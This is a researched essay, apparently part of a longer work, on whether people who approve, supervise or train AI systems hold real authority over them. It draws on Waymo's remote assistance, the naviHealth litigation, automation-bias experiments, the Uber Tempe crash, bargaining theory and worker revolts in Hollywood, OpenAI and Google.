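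The results were different for medicine. When the researchers added health sites that had opted out to the last stage of a longer training run, scores rose from 61.4% to 63.0% on one medical test and from 44.5% to 46.9% on a mixed test of health and science. Specialist publishers may therefore have material that developers would miss. However, the models were very small by commercial standards, and the tests did not measure how well a chatbot reports recent news.

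A strike also has to affect the model people are using. *Data Leverage* (2020) says a strike's success depends on whether regulation forces companies to retrain or delete their models regularly. Otherwise a company can keep running the old model while the strikers wait for it to become outdated.

Helping a competitor may work better than withholding data. In *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?*, Vincent and Hecht (2021) simulated users who gave their data to a small rival of a large company. Across four tasks, contributions from 20% of users brought the rival at least 80% of the way from a very poor system to the best possible one. Also deleting that data from the large company had little further effect, because the company already had so much that more data helped little. The rival still had much to gain from more data, so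 it had more reason to accept conditions. A group of nurses could offer such a rival their writing in return for a say in how its chatbot gives medical advice, if one existed and could afford to train a model.

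## Who decides when a person is a required step in running an AI system?

An operator is a person who approves, assists or supervises an AI system while it runs. Unlike the writers whose posts the model learned from, an operator can affect the running system, and some systems wait until an operator responds. Even then, the operator may decide very little if someone else has fixed the possible answers or penalizes disagreement.

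### Waymo's remote assistants

When a situation is ambiguous to a Waymo driverless taxi's software, the car sends a question to a remote assistant in Arizona, Michigan or the Philippines, who usually answers within seconds. The software may use the answer or reject it. Waymo called the onboard system the "primary, real-time authority for safe operation" in a letter to Congress quoted in Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). A specialist team in the United States can move a stopped car out of a traffic lane at two miles an hour, but Waymo told Congress that this had happened only in training.

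Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars. The fleet gave more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 for each hour that an assistant was on duty, so most rides can have involved little or no help. The assistants do not watch the cars between questions, so they will not know if a car misreads a scene without detecting any ambiguity.

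On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent an assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved. There was no crash, and the board has not yet determined the cause of the incident.

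The assistant's answer mattered a great deal, because the car had been standing still and moved off after receiving it. But the assistant chose neither the question nor the manoeuvre. Waymo had designed the software that determined when to send a question, what it would be and how to use the reply. The car could reject advice, but that did not help, because software that cannot tell whether the signals are on is unlikely to detect a wrong answer about them.

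One assistant's mistake does not explain all of Waymo's trouble with school buses. In December 2025, the company recalled 3,067 vehicles to correct software that could make them pass a stopped bus after slowing or stopping. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that the federal road safety regulator opened a review on 9 November 2026 of whether the correction had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said it had installed the new software in every affected car.

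### Whether the assistants are driving

Waymo told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that a remote assistant's guidance is "just one additional input". In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, objected that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a modern car's computer. He thinks a person who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving. He suggests that a car asking for help drops to a lower level of automation for a few tens of seconds, while a human and the software share the driving, then returns to driving itself.

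Koopman is right that checking a bus's signals is part of driving. But an ordinary driver who sees a school bus can decide to wait, whereas the assistant in Novi could only answer a question about the bus's lights. Doing part of a task does not give someone the right to decide how the whole task is done. Koopman also points out that only a legal person can bear legal responsibility, so a car cannot. A car cannot hold authority either, so the "authority" that Waymo attributes to the onboard system is the company's own.

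If a court accepted Koopman's argument and counted the assistant as the driver, the assistant would be legally responsible for the car's movements while having much less control over them than a driver has. Koopman himself wants the company, Waymo, to answer for the safety of the car and the assistant together, and to be open about the assistants' qualifications and legal position.

Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, put similar questions to seven companies that run or test automated vehicles. All seven refused to disclose how often their assistants step in, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Only Waymo had assistants abroad. They made up about half of its remote workforce and needed a local driving licence but not an American one. The average message delay between car and assistant ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300, and no federal rule sets a limit.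 Tesla's assistants can drive a car themselves at up to ten miles an hour.

All seven companies assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The report cites the Austin incident as a reason to doubt this, and raises the possibility that the assistant lacked an American licence or was looking at outdated images. Neither explanation seems likely, because the assistant was in Michigan, not the Philippines, and a delay of a fraction of a second matters little when the bus is standing still. The refusal to disclose the number of interventions is the more important finding, because without that number nobody outside the companies can tell how much the cars need remote assistants.

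### Formal and real authority

The remote assistants lack the right to decide. Other operators have that right but control little, because the system has more information about each case than they do. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained how this happens between people in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They distinguished formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions and depends on who has the information.

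In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among several projects. Some projects would be disastrous, so someone who knows nothing about them would rather do nothing than pick one at random. Each investigates and may or may not learn what the projects are worth. If the boss learns this, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate does, he recommends his favourite, and she approves it because his interests are close enough to hers. If neither does, they choose no project.

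Suppose the boss is informed 10% of the time and the subordinate 90% of the time, independently of each other.

| | Subordinate informed (90%) | Subordinate uninformed (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Boss informed (10%) | Boss's choice: 9% | Boss's choice: 1% |
| Boss uninformed (90%) | Subordinate's choice: 81% | No project: 9% |

The subordinate's choice prevails in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9), although the boss could have overruled him in all of them. The boss makes her own choice in only 10%.

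The same arithmetic applies to a person who approves an AI system's recommendations. Suppose the bank gave its clerk a real right to refuse loans but only enough time to study one application in ten, and the model produced a usable recommendation for nine in ten. If she followed it whenever she had not studied the file, the model's recommendation would settle 81 of every 100 applications. Her right to refuse would change who decides about ten of the 100.

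This is not necessarily bad for the boss. If she and the subordinate favour the same project in 60% of cases, then she gets what she would have chosen in about 49 of the 81 cases. In the other 32, she approves something she would have replaced had she known more. Following a good adviser saves time, and a boss who insisted on investigating everything could not employ many people. The arrangement becomes worrying when their interests diverge or when the boss cannot tell that they have.

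If the boss investigated more and were informed half the time, the subordinate's choice would prevail in only 45% of cases. But in Aghion and Tirole's model, he would have less reason to investigate because she would overrule him more often. A boss who wants her staff to find things out may therefore do better to stay too busy to check everything, or to give them the formal right to decide.

People can lose motivation when software overrules them. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans, models an employer who can let either a worker or an AI system make the final choice. The AI's choice may be closer to what the employer wants, but a worker who expects the AI to decide has little reason to study the case, so the employer loses whatever the worker would have found out. An employer who needs that effort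 is more likely to give the worker the final say, and may prefer a less reliable AI so that the worker keeps paying attention.

The result is theoretical, and few companies would buy worse software on purpose. But it shows that it is hard to keep a person checking carefully when the recommender is nearly perfect. The better the bank's lending model gets, the fewer bad loans the clerk will find in the files, and the sooner she will stop reading them carefully.

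Aghion and Tirole assume that a subordinate either knows what the projects are worth or makes no recommendation. This assumption fits AI badly, because an AI system can confidently make a wrong recommendation, and the person approving it may have no sign of the error.

### Predicted days in a nursing home

Staff who know the case can also lose control if their employer penalises them for disagreeing with the software. That is the allegation against naviHealth, which decides for American health insurers how long to pay for nursing-home care after an illness or injury. UnitedHealth, the country's largest health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020.

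NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a patient with others in a database of six million people, using details such as diagnosis, age and living situation, to predict how long the patient will stay and set a target discharge date. Casey Ross and Bob Herman, reporters for the health news site STAT, described one patient's case in an article reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. The software predicted that Frances Walter, who was 85 and had a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. Her insurer, which had hired naviHealth but was not UnitedHealth, stopped paying on the 17th day. According to medical notes from that month, she could not dress, use the toilet or push a walking frame without help.

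A person did take part in that decision. Two days before the insurer issued the denial, a medical director at naviHealth concluded that Walter no longer qualified for care, citing the 16.6 days. More than a year later, a federal judge found the decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that Walter was owed payment for more than three weeks of treatment.

Other staff described pressure to follow the prediction. According to STAT's *Denied by AI*, NaviHealth set an overall target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the software predicted, and employees who did not comply could lose their jobs. For a stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. Because the target was overall, an employee might be able to let one patient stay longer, but only if others left early. Across 20 such stays, the margin would total a little over three days, so one patient who needed an extra week would exceed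 it.

This differs from the 81% in Aghion and Tirole's model, where the boss follows advice because she knows too little to do better. NaviHealth's staff could read patients' notes, and some spoke to the patients or their nursing homes. The staff complained that the technology was taking over decisions that needed their medical judgement. To have real authority, a person needs information about the case and the ability to act on it without being punished.

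UnitedHealth disputes this account. A spokesperson for Optum, the part of UnitedHealth that runs naviHealth, told the trade publication Becker's that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" and only guides staff, families and care providers on what help a patient may need (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). The company says coverage depends on the government's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

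Denials rose while UnitedHealth was automating more of the process. The insurer refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. UnitedHealth's denial rate for skilled nursing homes was nine times higher in 2022 than in 2019. These figures don't show that the software made the decisions, and the report found the data troubling whether they came from "predictive technology or human discretion". It also warned that reviewers may face pressure to rubber-stamp an algorithm's recommendation even when a company uses the algorithm only to approve requests.

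### The case against UnitedHealth

Families of two patients sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in November 2023. The first plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (2026).

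The complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and that they won about 90% of their appeals. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, notes that the second figure is the source of the widely repeated claim that the software has a 90% error rate. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the figure does not measure how often the software is wrong. The low appeal rate suggests that UnitedHealth could expect very few of its denials to be reviewed, whether or not they were correct.

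Federal law blocked several of the families' legal claims. The remaining ones rest on the insurer's own documents, in which it told customers that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about insurance claims, so the court must find out who made those decisions. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 9 March 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions. The company also had to produce records on the performance reviews, pay and discipline of the staff who recommended how much care to cover, including medical directors. The judge did not require it to hand over the software's source code.

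These records should be much more useful than a list of the doctors who signed the denials, because signatures could prove that a doctor was a required step but not that the doctor was free to decide differently. If the records show that doctors regularly extended stays beyond the prediction and kept their jobs, UnitedHealth's description of the tool as a guide will be much more convincing.

No court has ruled on what role the software played. In August 2026, the two sides were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence under a doctrine that can protect prices filed with a regulator. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026), the families' lawyers replied that the defence came too late. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), Magistrate Judge Elkins gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them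 represent all affected customers. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than four years after it began.

### When the recommendation is wrong

People follow wrong recommendations even when nobody threatens to fire them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias by asking 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

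| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists did much better than the others but still got more than half of the cases wrong. The radiologists had formal authority over the grade, so they could ignore the suggestion, and the images gave them the information they needed to use that authority.

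Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI tools, including how to check their output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with ChatGPT's recommendations available. The group given sound recommendations for all six cases scored 85% on average, and the group given recommendations with deliberate errors in three scored 73%.

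The study was small, and doctors with a real patient would have more to go on than a written case. The tool was also wrong half the time, which would be unusual in real work. This could have made the experiment easier, because frequent errors give people a reason to be suspicious. A system that is wrong once in 200 cases gives them very little practice at catching errors.

How an employer sets up the task also affects how much people check. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues gave 2,784 people AI-generated suggestions to review. Some only had to flag errors, while others also had to correct them. Those who had to make corrections engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. Participants could accept a suggestion with one click, but disagreeing took work. Many workplaces have the same imbalance, for example when a clerk can approve a loan at once but has to write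 a paragraph to refuse it. In the experiment, people who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who liked it.

These experiments show that a rule requiring human approval can leave a large share of errors in place, even when the reviewers are skilled and trying to do well. Human review can still help, because the very experienced radiologists corrected nearly half of the wrong suggestions, and each correction could spare a patient a missed cancer or a needless biopsy.

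### Approving what an AI agent does

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching for flights, filling in a form and paying. A person who approves its actions has to judge each step and whether the steps make sense together. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users see so many requests that they stop paying close attention. They also cite research on experienced programmers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

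He, Demartini and Gadiraju tested approval of this kind in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025). Their 248 participants supervised an AI assistant on six simulated everyday tasks, including booking flights and making credit card payments. The assistant wrote a plan, then carried it out. Only some participants could edit the plan, and some supervised each step while others let the assistant work alone. Supervision helped when the plan was good and the task needed a person's input. But people easily trusted flawed plans that looked plausible, and then had little reason to question the steps that followed.

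Such results make it hard to interpret figures on how often people take part. According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This figure measures how often people were needed, not how much control they had. It counts an engineer who redesigned a change the same as one who typed a short instruction and accepted the result. Steering can be a strong form of control, since choosing the goal is an important decision. But measuring engineers' control would require knowing how often they rejected a change or altered its purpose, and whether anyone overruled them. A company that required a person to approve every change would report 100%, even if that person never refused one.

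Long use of AI can also weaken the skills a person needs to disagree with it. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more work a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, but the operator still has to take over in the cases the machine cannot handle.

Budzyń and colleagues found signs that doctors lose skill after working with AI in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). Four Polish centres had introduced an AI tool that highlights possible growths during bowel examinations. The researchers looked only at examinations done without the tool. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these patients before the centres introduced the tool and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so a change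 in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain some of the fall. If loss of skill explains most of it, a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the tool's mistakes will have weaker checks each year, even if its rules stay the same.

### The Tempe crash

When an AI system causes harm, the nearest human operator may take most of the blame despite having had limited control over what the system did. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technological system and the companies behind it. She developed the idea from older accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

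On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driven by software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. She could intervene, but she was not a required step in running the car, because it could keep moving without any action from her.

The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movement each time the classification changed. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a crash was imminent, but Uber had built in a one-second delay to prevent needless emergency braking, so the alarm sounded 0.2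 seconds before the car hit her.

Vasquez had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, and a television programme was streaming on her phone. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and failure to deal with the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works. Uber had recently cut the staff in each test car from two to one, and it disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

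Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable for the death. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation.

Elish's term fits this case only in part. Vasquez had a brake pedal, the right to use it and a clear duty to watch the road. She had far more control than the assistant in Novi had over the car in Austin, so she was more than a bystander. But the automation-bias experiments give good reason to expect that some operators in her position will stop paying attention, and Uber could have planned for that by keeping a second person in the car or leaving the factory automatic braking on. Vasquez could not make either of those decisions, and prosecutors charged only her.

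## When does being needed give people power?

The best argument against separating being needed from having authority is that people whom an AI system needs can refuse to work. If all of Waymo's remote assistants logged off at once, its cars would get no help with scenes they could not interpret, and Waymo would have to negotiate. Refusing to work can even give people more power than a right would. If every clerk at the bank stopped clicking, no loans would go out, whereas the risk officer can suspend the lending model only while her colleagues respect her orders.

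Many rights began as concessions to people who had refused something. Workers won collective agreements by striking, and parliaments gained powers because kings needed them to approve taxes. Whether needed people gain authority by refusing depends on how easily the other side can do without them, and on what they ask for.

### Power as the other side's dependence

A rule from sociology explains why one clerk's refusal achieves so little. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, and argued that it equals B's dependence on A:

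power of A over B = dependence of B on A

B's dependence on A grows with how much B wants what A provides and shrinks as B finds other ways to get it. The bank hardly depends on the clerk, because a colleague could replace her, but she depends on the bank for her wages. The bank therefore has much more power over her than she has over it, unless another employer would hire her quickly.

Emerson used the same idea to explain why groups value some jobs more than others. He asked whether people rank physicists above plumbers because physics matters more or because physicists are harder to replace, and suggested that scarcity is the deciding factor. This would help explain why most data labellers are paid little.

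In Emerson's account, the weaker party can improve its position in four ways. It can want less of what the stronger party offers, find another source for it, make the stronger party value the relationship more, or join with others so that the stronger party has no alternative to them. For example, a labeller can find a second client as another source of income, or join a union to take away the client's alternatives.

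Emerson also thought that authority grows out of such coalitions. A dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. The faculty also limits the dean's power, since it would side with the professor if the dean told the professor to polish the dean's car. Being needed can therefore lead to authority, but only if other people come to treat the needed person's decisions as binding.

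### A lab and nine labellers

Suppose a lab needs any two of nine available labellers to finish a project worth 12. With fewer than two it produces nothing, and a third adds no value. Game theory has two standard ways to work out how much each party gets.

The core is the set of divisions that no group could improve on by leaving and working separately. Here the only such division gives the lab 12 and each labeller 0. If one labeller were to get 1, the lab and the other eight could drop her, still produce 12 and share her 1 among themselves. The same reasoning applies to every labeller, even though the project needs labellers as a group.

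The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, gives a less harsh result. Each party gets the value that its arrival would add if the ten arrived in random order, averaged over all possible orders. The lab adds 12 if at least two labellers have already arrived, which means it must arrive third or later. The chance of that is 8 in 10, so the lab gets 0.8 × 12 = 9.6. The labellers share the other 2.4, or about 0.27 each.

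If all nine labellers bargain as one, neither side can produce anything without the other, and the Shapley value gives each side 6.

| Situation | Lab gets | Labellers get in total | Each labeller gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine labellers bargain separately | 9.6 | 2.4 | About 0.27 |
| Seven form a union, two stay outside | 7 | 5 | About 0.43 in the union, 1 outside |
| All nine bargain as one | 6 | 6 | About 0.67 |
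| Only two labellers exist, and they bargain separately | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Two outsiders are enough to weaken the union badly. The lab can finish the project with either them or the union, so the core again gives the lab everything. Even under the Shapley value, each outsider gets more than twice as much as each union member, which gives members a reason to leave.

Scarcity helps labellers more than organisation does. When there are only two labellers, the project needs both, and each gets as much as the lab. By this formula, forming a union would hurt them, because they would split 6 between them instead of 8. Unions are most useful to workers whom an employer could otherwise play off against one another.

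Neither method determines what the lab may do with the finished model. A labeller who gets 4 instead of 0.27 is much better off, but the lab still writes the instructions and decides how the model should behave. Labellers with enough bargaining power could ask for a veto over these decisions as part of their payment. A veto in an enforceable contract would outlast their bargaining power, which ends with the project.

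### Who should own the asset

Ownership is one such lasting right. In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore treated the owner of an asset as the person who can stop others from using it. They used the Shapley value to work out how ownership affects what people earn, and therefore how much effort they put in beforehand. They found that if an asset is useless to everyone else without a particular person, that person should own it.

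Suppose a doctor designs a system for testing medical chatbots, and only she can run it. Improving it would take effort she values at 3 and raise its value to a lab by 4. If the lab owns the system, neither side can use it without the other, so they split the gain equally. She would get only 2, so she doesn't make the improvement. If she owns the system and several labs want it, she can keep nearly all of the 4, and the improvement is worth making. The lab loses little by not owning the system, because it could not have used it without her.

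The answer changes if any of nine trained people can run the system. The lab can then improve it without worrying that one operator will hold out for a share of the gain, so owning the system encourages the lab to invest in it. If one of the nine owned the system, she could shut out the lab and the other eight, who would all have less reason to put work into it. Hart and Moore's reasoning therefore supports lab ownership when the workers are replaceable.

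Their theory is about which arrangement creates the most value, and it does not predict that indispensable people will get control. The doctor may not be able to afford the system, or the lab may refuse to sell. The theory gives no reason for most labellers and moderators to have control, because others can do their jobs. A case for giving them authority would have to rest on something else, such as fairness or what they know about the system's mistakes.

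### The Hollywood writers' strike

Workers who were organised and hard to replace won some control over AI in Hollywood in 2023. The Writers Guild of America, the union for American film and television writers, wanted higher pay, minimum staffing and limits on AI. The studios' bargaining body, the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, rejected the AI proposals and offered annual meetings about technology. The writers went on strike on 2 May. According to Fortune (2023), the strike had largely shut down American film and television production three months later.

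The pressure still took a long time to work. In an update to members on 8 September, WGA (2023) complained that the studios had made only one proposal in 130 days, on 11 August. The studios' own timeline, from AMPTP (2023), lists three packages before the strike and no others until that date. The two sides settled after 148 days. WGA's *The Campaign* values the deal at $233 million a year. The studios had offered $86 million before the strike, and the guild had asked for $429 million.

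| Question about AI | Guild's demand in May 2023 | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI write scripts? | AI may not write or rewrite them | AI does not count as a writer, and its text does not count as literary material | Unchanged |
| Must writers use AI? | Not listed separately | Companies cannot require it; writers may use it if the company consents | Unchanged |
| Must companies disclose AI text? | Not listed separately | Yes, if they give it to a writer | Unchanged |
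| Can companies train AI on scripts? | No | No agreed ban; the guild may still argue that the contract or the law forbids it | Companies must notify the guild of certain training licences, and it may request a discussion |

The rule that companies cannot require writers to use AI gives writers a real but narrow right to decide. A writer can refuse to use ChatGPT even if the studio thinks she is being unreasonable. The rule on literary material protects writers' credit and pay, because a studio cannot treat an AI draft as the work of an earlier writer. But VICE pointed out that the studios did not give up using AI themselves.

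The writers gained least on AI training, where the studios had little need of their cooperation. Studios usually own the scripts they have paid for, so a strike withholds only new ones. People on a data strike are in much the same position, because a company can go on using their past contributions.

The 2026 contract did little to change this. It took weeks of negotiation but no writers' strike (Fortune, 2026), and 90% of those who voted approved it (WGA East, *Press Room*, 2026). According to the WGA summary, companies must give written notice if they license writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers, but cannot veto it. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* described this as making such licensing "slightly more onerous". On training, the guild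 has little more than the right to a meeting, which is roughly what the studios had offered on AI in general three years earlier.

The guild had a way to deal with the two outsiders in the bargaining example. Its contracts covered the major studios, its members could not write for them during the strike, and it threatened to bar any non-member who did so from joining later. Actors also went on strike that July. American labour law prevented the studios from dismissing writers for striking, though it generally lets employers hire replacements.

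The guild's own employees had less leverage when they went on strike in 2026. The guild cancelled its West Coast awards show, but it still reached its deal with the studios during the staff strike. The staff union said strikers had lost their health insurance, according to NPR's *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* (2026). The guild evidently needed these employees more to run an awards show than to negotiate a contract.

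### The OpenAI staff revolt

OpenAI's employees got most of what they wanted in less than a week. On Friday 17 November 2023, the company's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that by the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated him. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported that the letter had about 500 signatures at the start of that day, and that several employees posted the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people".

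The threat was credible because, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*, the letter said Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computers, so staff could have continued much of their work there. In Emerson's terms, only the employees had an alternative. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) quoted a prediction that OpenAI would be "a shell of what it once was" without the people behind its products.

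Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Most of the old directors left, but Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, stayed. Bret Taylor, whom the letter had suggested as a director, became chair. According to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, investors as well as staff were trying to bring Altman back, and Microsoft had signalled that it would not object. It is hard to say how the revolt would have ended if the investors had supported the board.

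This case is the best evidence that being needed can defeat formal authority. Nobody seriously disputed the board's right to dismiss Altman, but the board could not make the decision last. The employees did not gain that right themselves. They received no board seats and no vote on future chief executives, so if the new board had dismissed him, they would have had to threaten to leave again.

The revolt also shows that needed people do not always use their power to make AI safer. The board controlled OpenAI on behalf of a non-profit whose stated mission was to benefit humanity, and it was meant to be able to overrule commercial interests. Many of the employees who opposed it owned stakes in the company and were expecting a share sale that valued it at about $86 billion. They may also have believed that the board had acted badly, since it gave them very little explanation.

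### Two protests at Google

Google's employees had won a dispute over military AI five years earlier. Google had a contract to help with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a petition asking the company to cancel the contract and promise never to build warfare technology. About a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year, and published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons.

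The petition changed Google's conduct but gave the employees no lasting say. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. The principles were company policy, which Google could revise without asking the staff who had campaigned for them. In February 2025 it dropped the pledge not to work on weapons. If the employees had won a collective agreement requiring their consent to military projects, Google would have had to negotiate before making that change.

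A later protest at Google failed. In April 2024, employees occupied offices in New York and California to demand that the company end Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion for Google and Amazon to provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. Police arrested nine people, and Google kept the contract and dismissed about 50 employees. Google said that protesters had disrupted their colleagues' work, while the organisers said that some of those dismissed had not taken part.

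Several differences may explain the result. Far fewer people risked their jobs over Nimbus than signed the Maven petition, and the Nimbus contract was much larger than the Maven contract was at signing. Google had also cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023, so it was probably less afraid of losing engineers than in 2018. Its managers may simply have become less willing to let staff influence which customers it served.

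### What makes a refusal effective

In these cases, refusal worked best when the employer could not quickly replace the workers and nearly all of them refused together. TikTok's moderators in Berlin were organised but easy to replace, and Sama dismissed its moderators' leader before they could strike.

A refusal also gives workers more power when it hurts the other side quickly, because workers usually run out of money before a large company does. OpenAI could have lost most of its engineers in a week. The studios had finished films and programmes to release, and they held out for nearly five months. A data strike can take even longer to have any effect.

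Laws against dismissing strikers matter most to people who cannot easily find another job. OpenAI's staff hardly needed such a law because Microsoft had offered them jobs, but a content moderator whose family depends on her wages may not dare to strike without one. The law can give her time to organise, although it does not make her harder to replace.

A successful refusal gives people authority only if the settlement includes a right to decide. The clearest example here is the writers' right to refuse AI tools, which they can use on each new project for as long as the contract lasts, without another strike. Altman's return and Google's principles, by contrast, were favourable decisions that somebody else could later reverse.

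All of these disputes are well known, and most of the people in them had better pay and more public attention than a typical data labeller. Many refusals never reach the news and end with one person losing an account. The cases help explain how refusal can work, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does.

### Bengio's call to leave the frontier labs

Researchers at the leading AI companies have scarce skills and plenty of other job options, so they may have more bargaining power than anyone else who works on AI. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned about the risks AI companies were taking. Others had resigned with similar warnings, but this time key employees who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are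 'gambling with our lives'*).

In an open letter in the newsletter Transformer on 8 October, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) called on researchers who truly prioritise safety to leave AI companies. He accepted that there are real reasons to stay, notably that staff have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected the argument that the United States must win a race against China, and each company's belief that only it would use advanced AI responsibly.

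Bengio is partly recruiting, since he wants people to join organisations such as LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. That is a reason to check his claims about LawZero's prospects, but his argument about the companies does not depend on those claims.

The main argument for staying is that a company can replace a cautious researcher with a less cautious one. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that when an organisation declines, the people who care most about its quality may be the first to leave, and it then loses the critics most likely to improve it. If everyone who worried about safety left Anthropic or OpenAI, fewer people would be there to object to a dangerous release or tell outsiders about it.

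This argument works only if the people who stay object. Coxon told TIME magazine, in a passage that Bengio quotes, that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and chosen to "put their head down" and make their own work as safe as they could. That may improve one part of a model, but it puts no pressure on the company to slow down. The Anthropic employees who publicly supported Coxon's warning used more of the influence their position gave them. Their support shows that staff can speak out without leaving, but not that the company will act on what they say.

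Bengio's proposal differs from a strike because he does not ask researchers to make any demand when they leave. If they leave one at a time, each is like one of the nine labellers, and the company can hire someone else. They would have more bargaining power if a large group threatened to leave together unless the company met a demand, such as giving an outside body a veto over its releases. OpenAI's staff made that kind of joint threat in 2023, but they were demanding Altman's return, which investors also wanted. Investors would probably oppose a demand to slow down.

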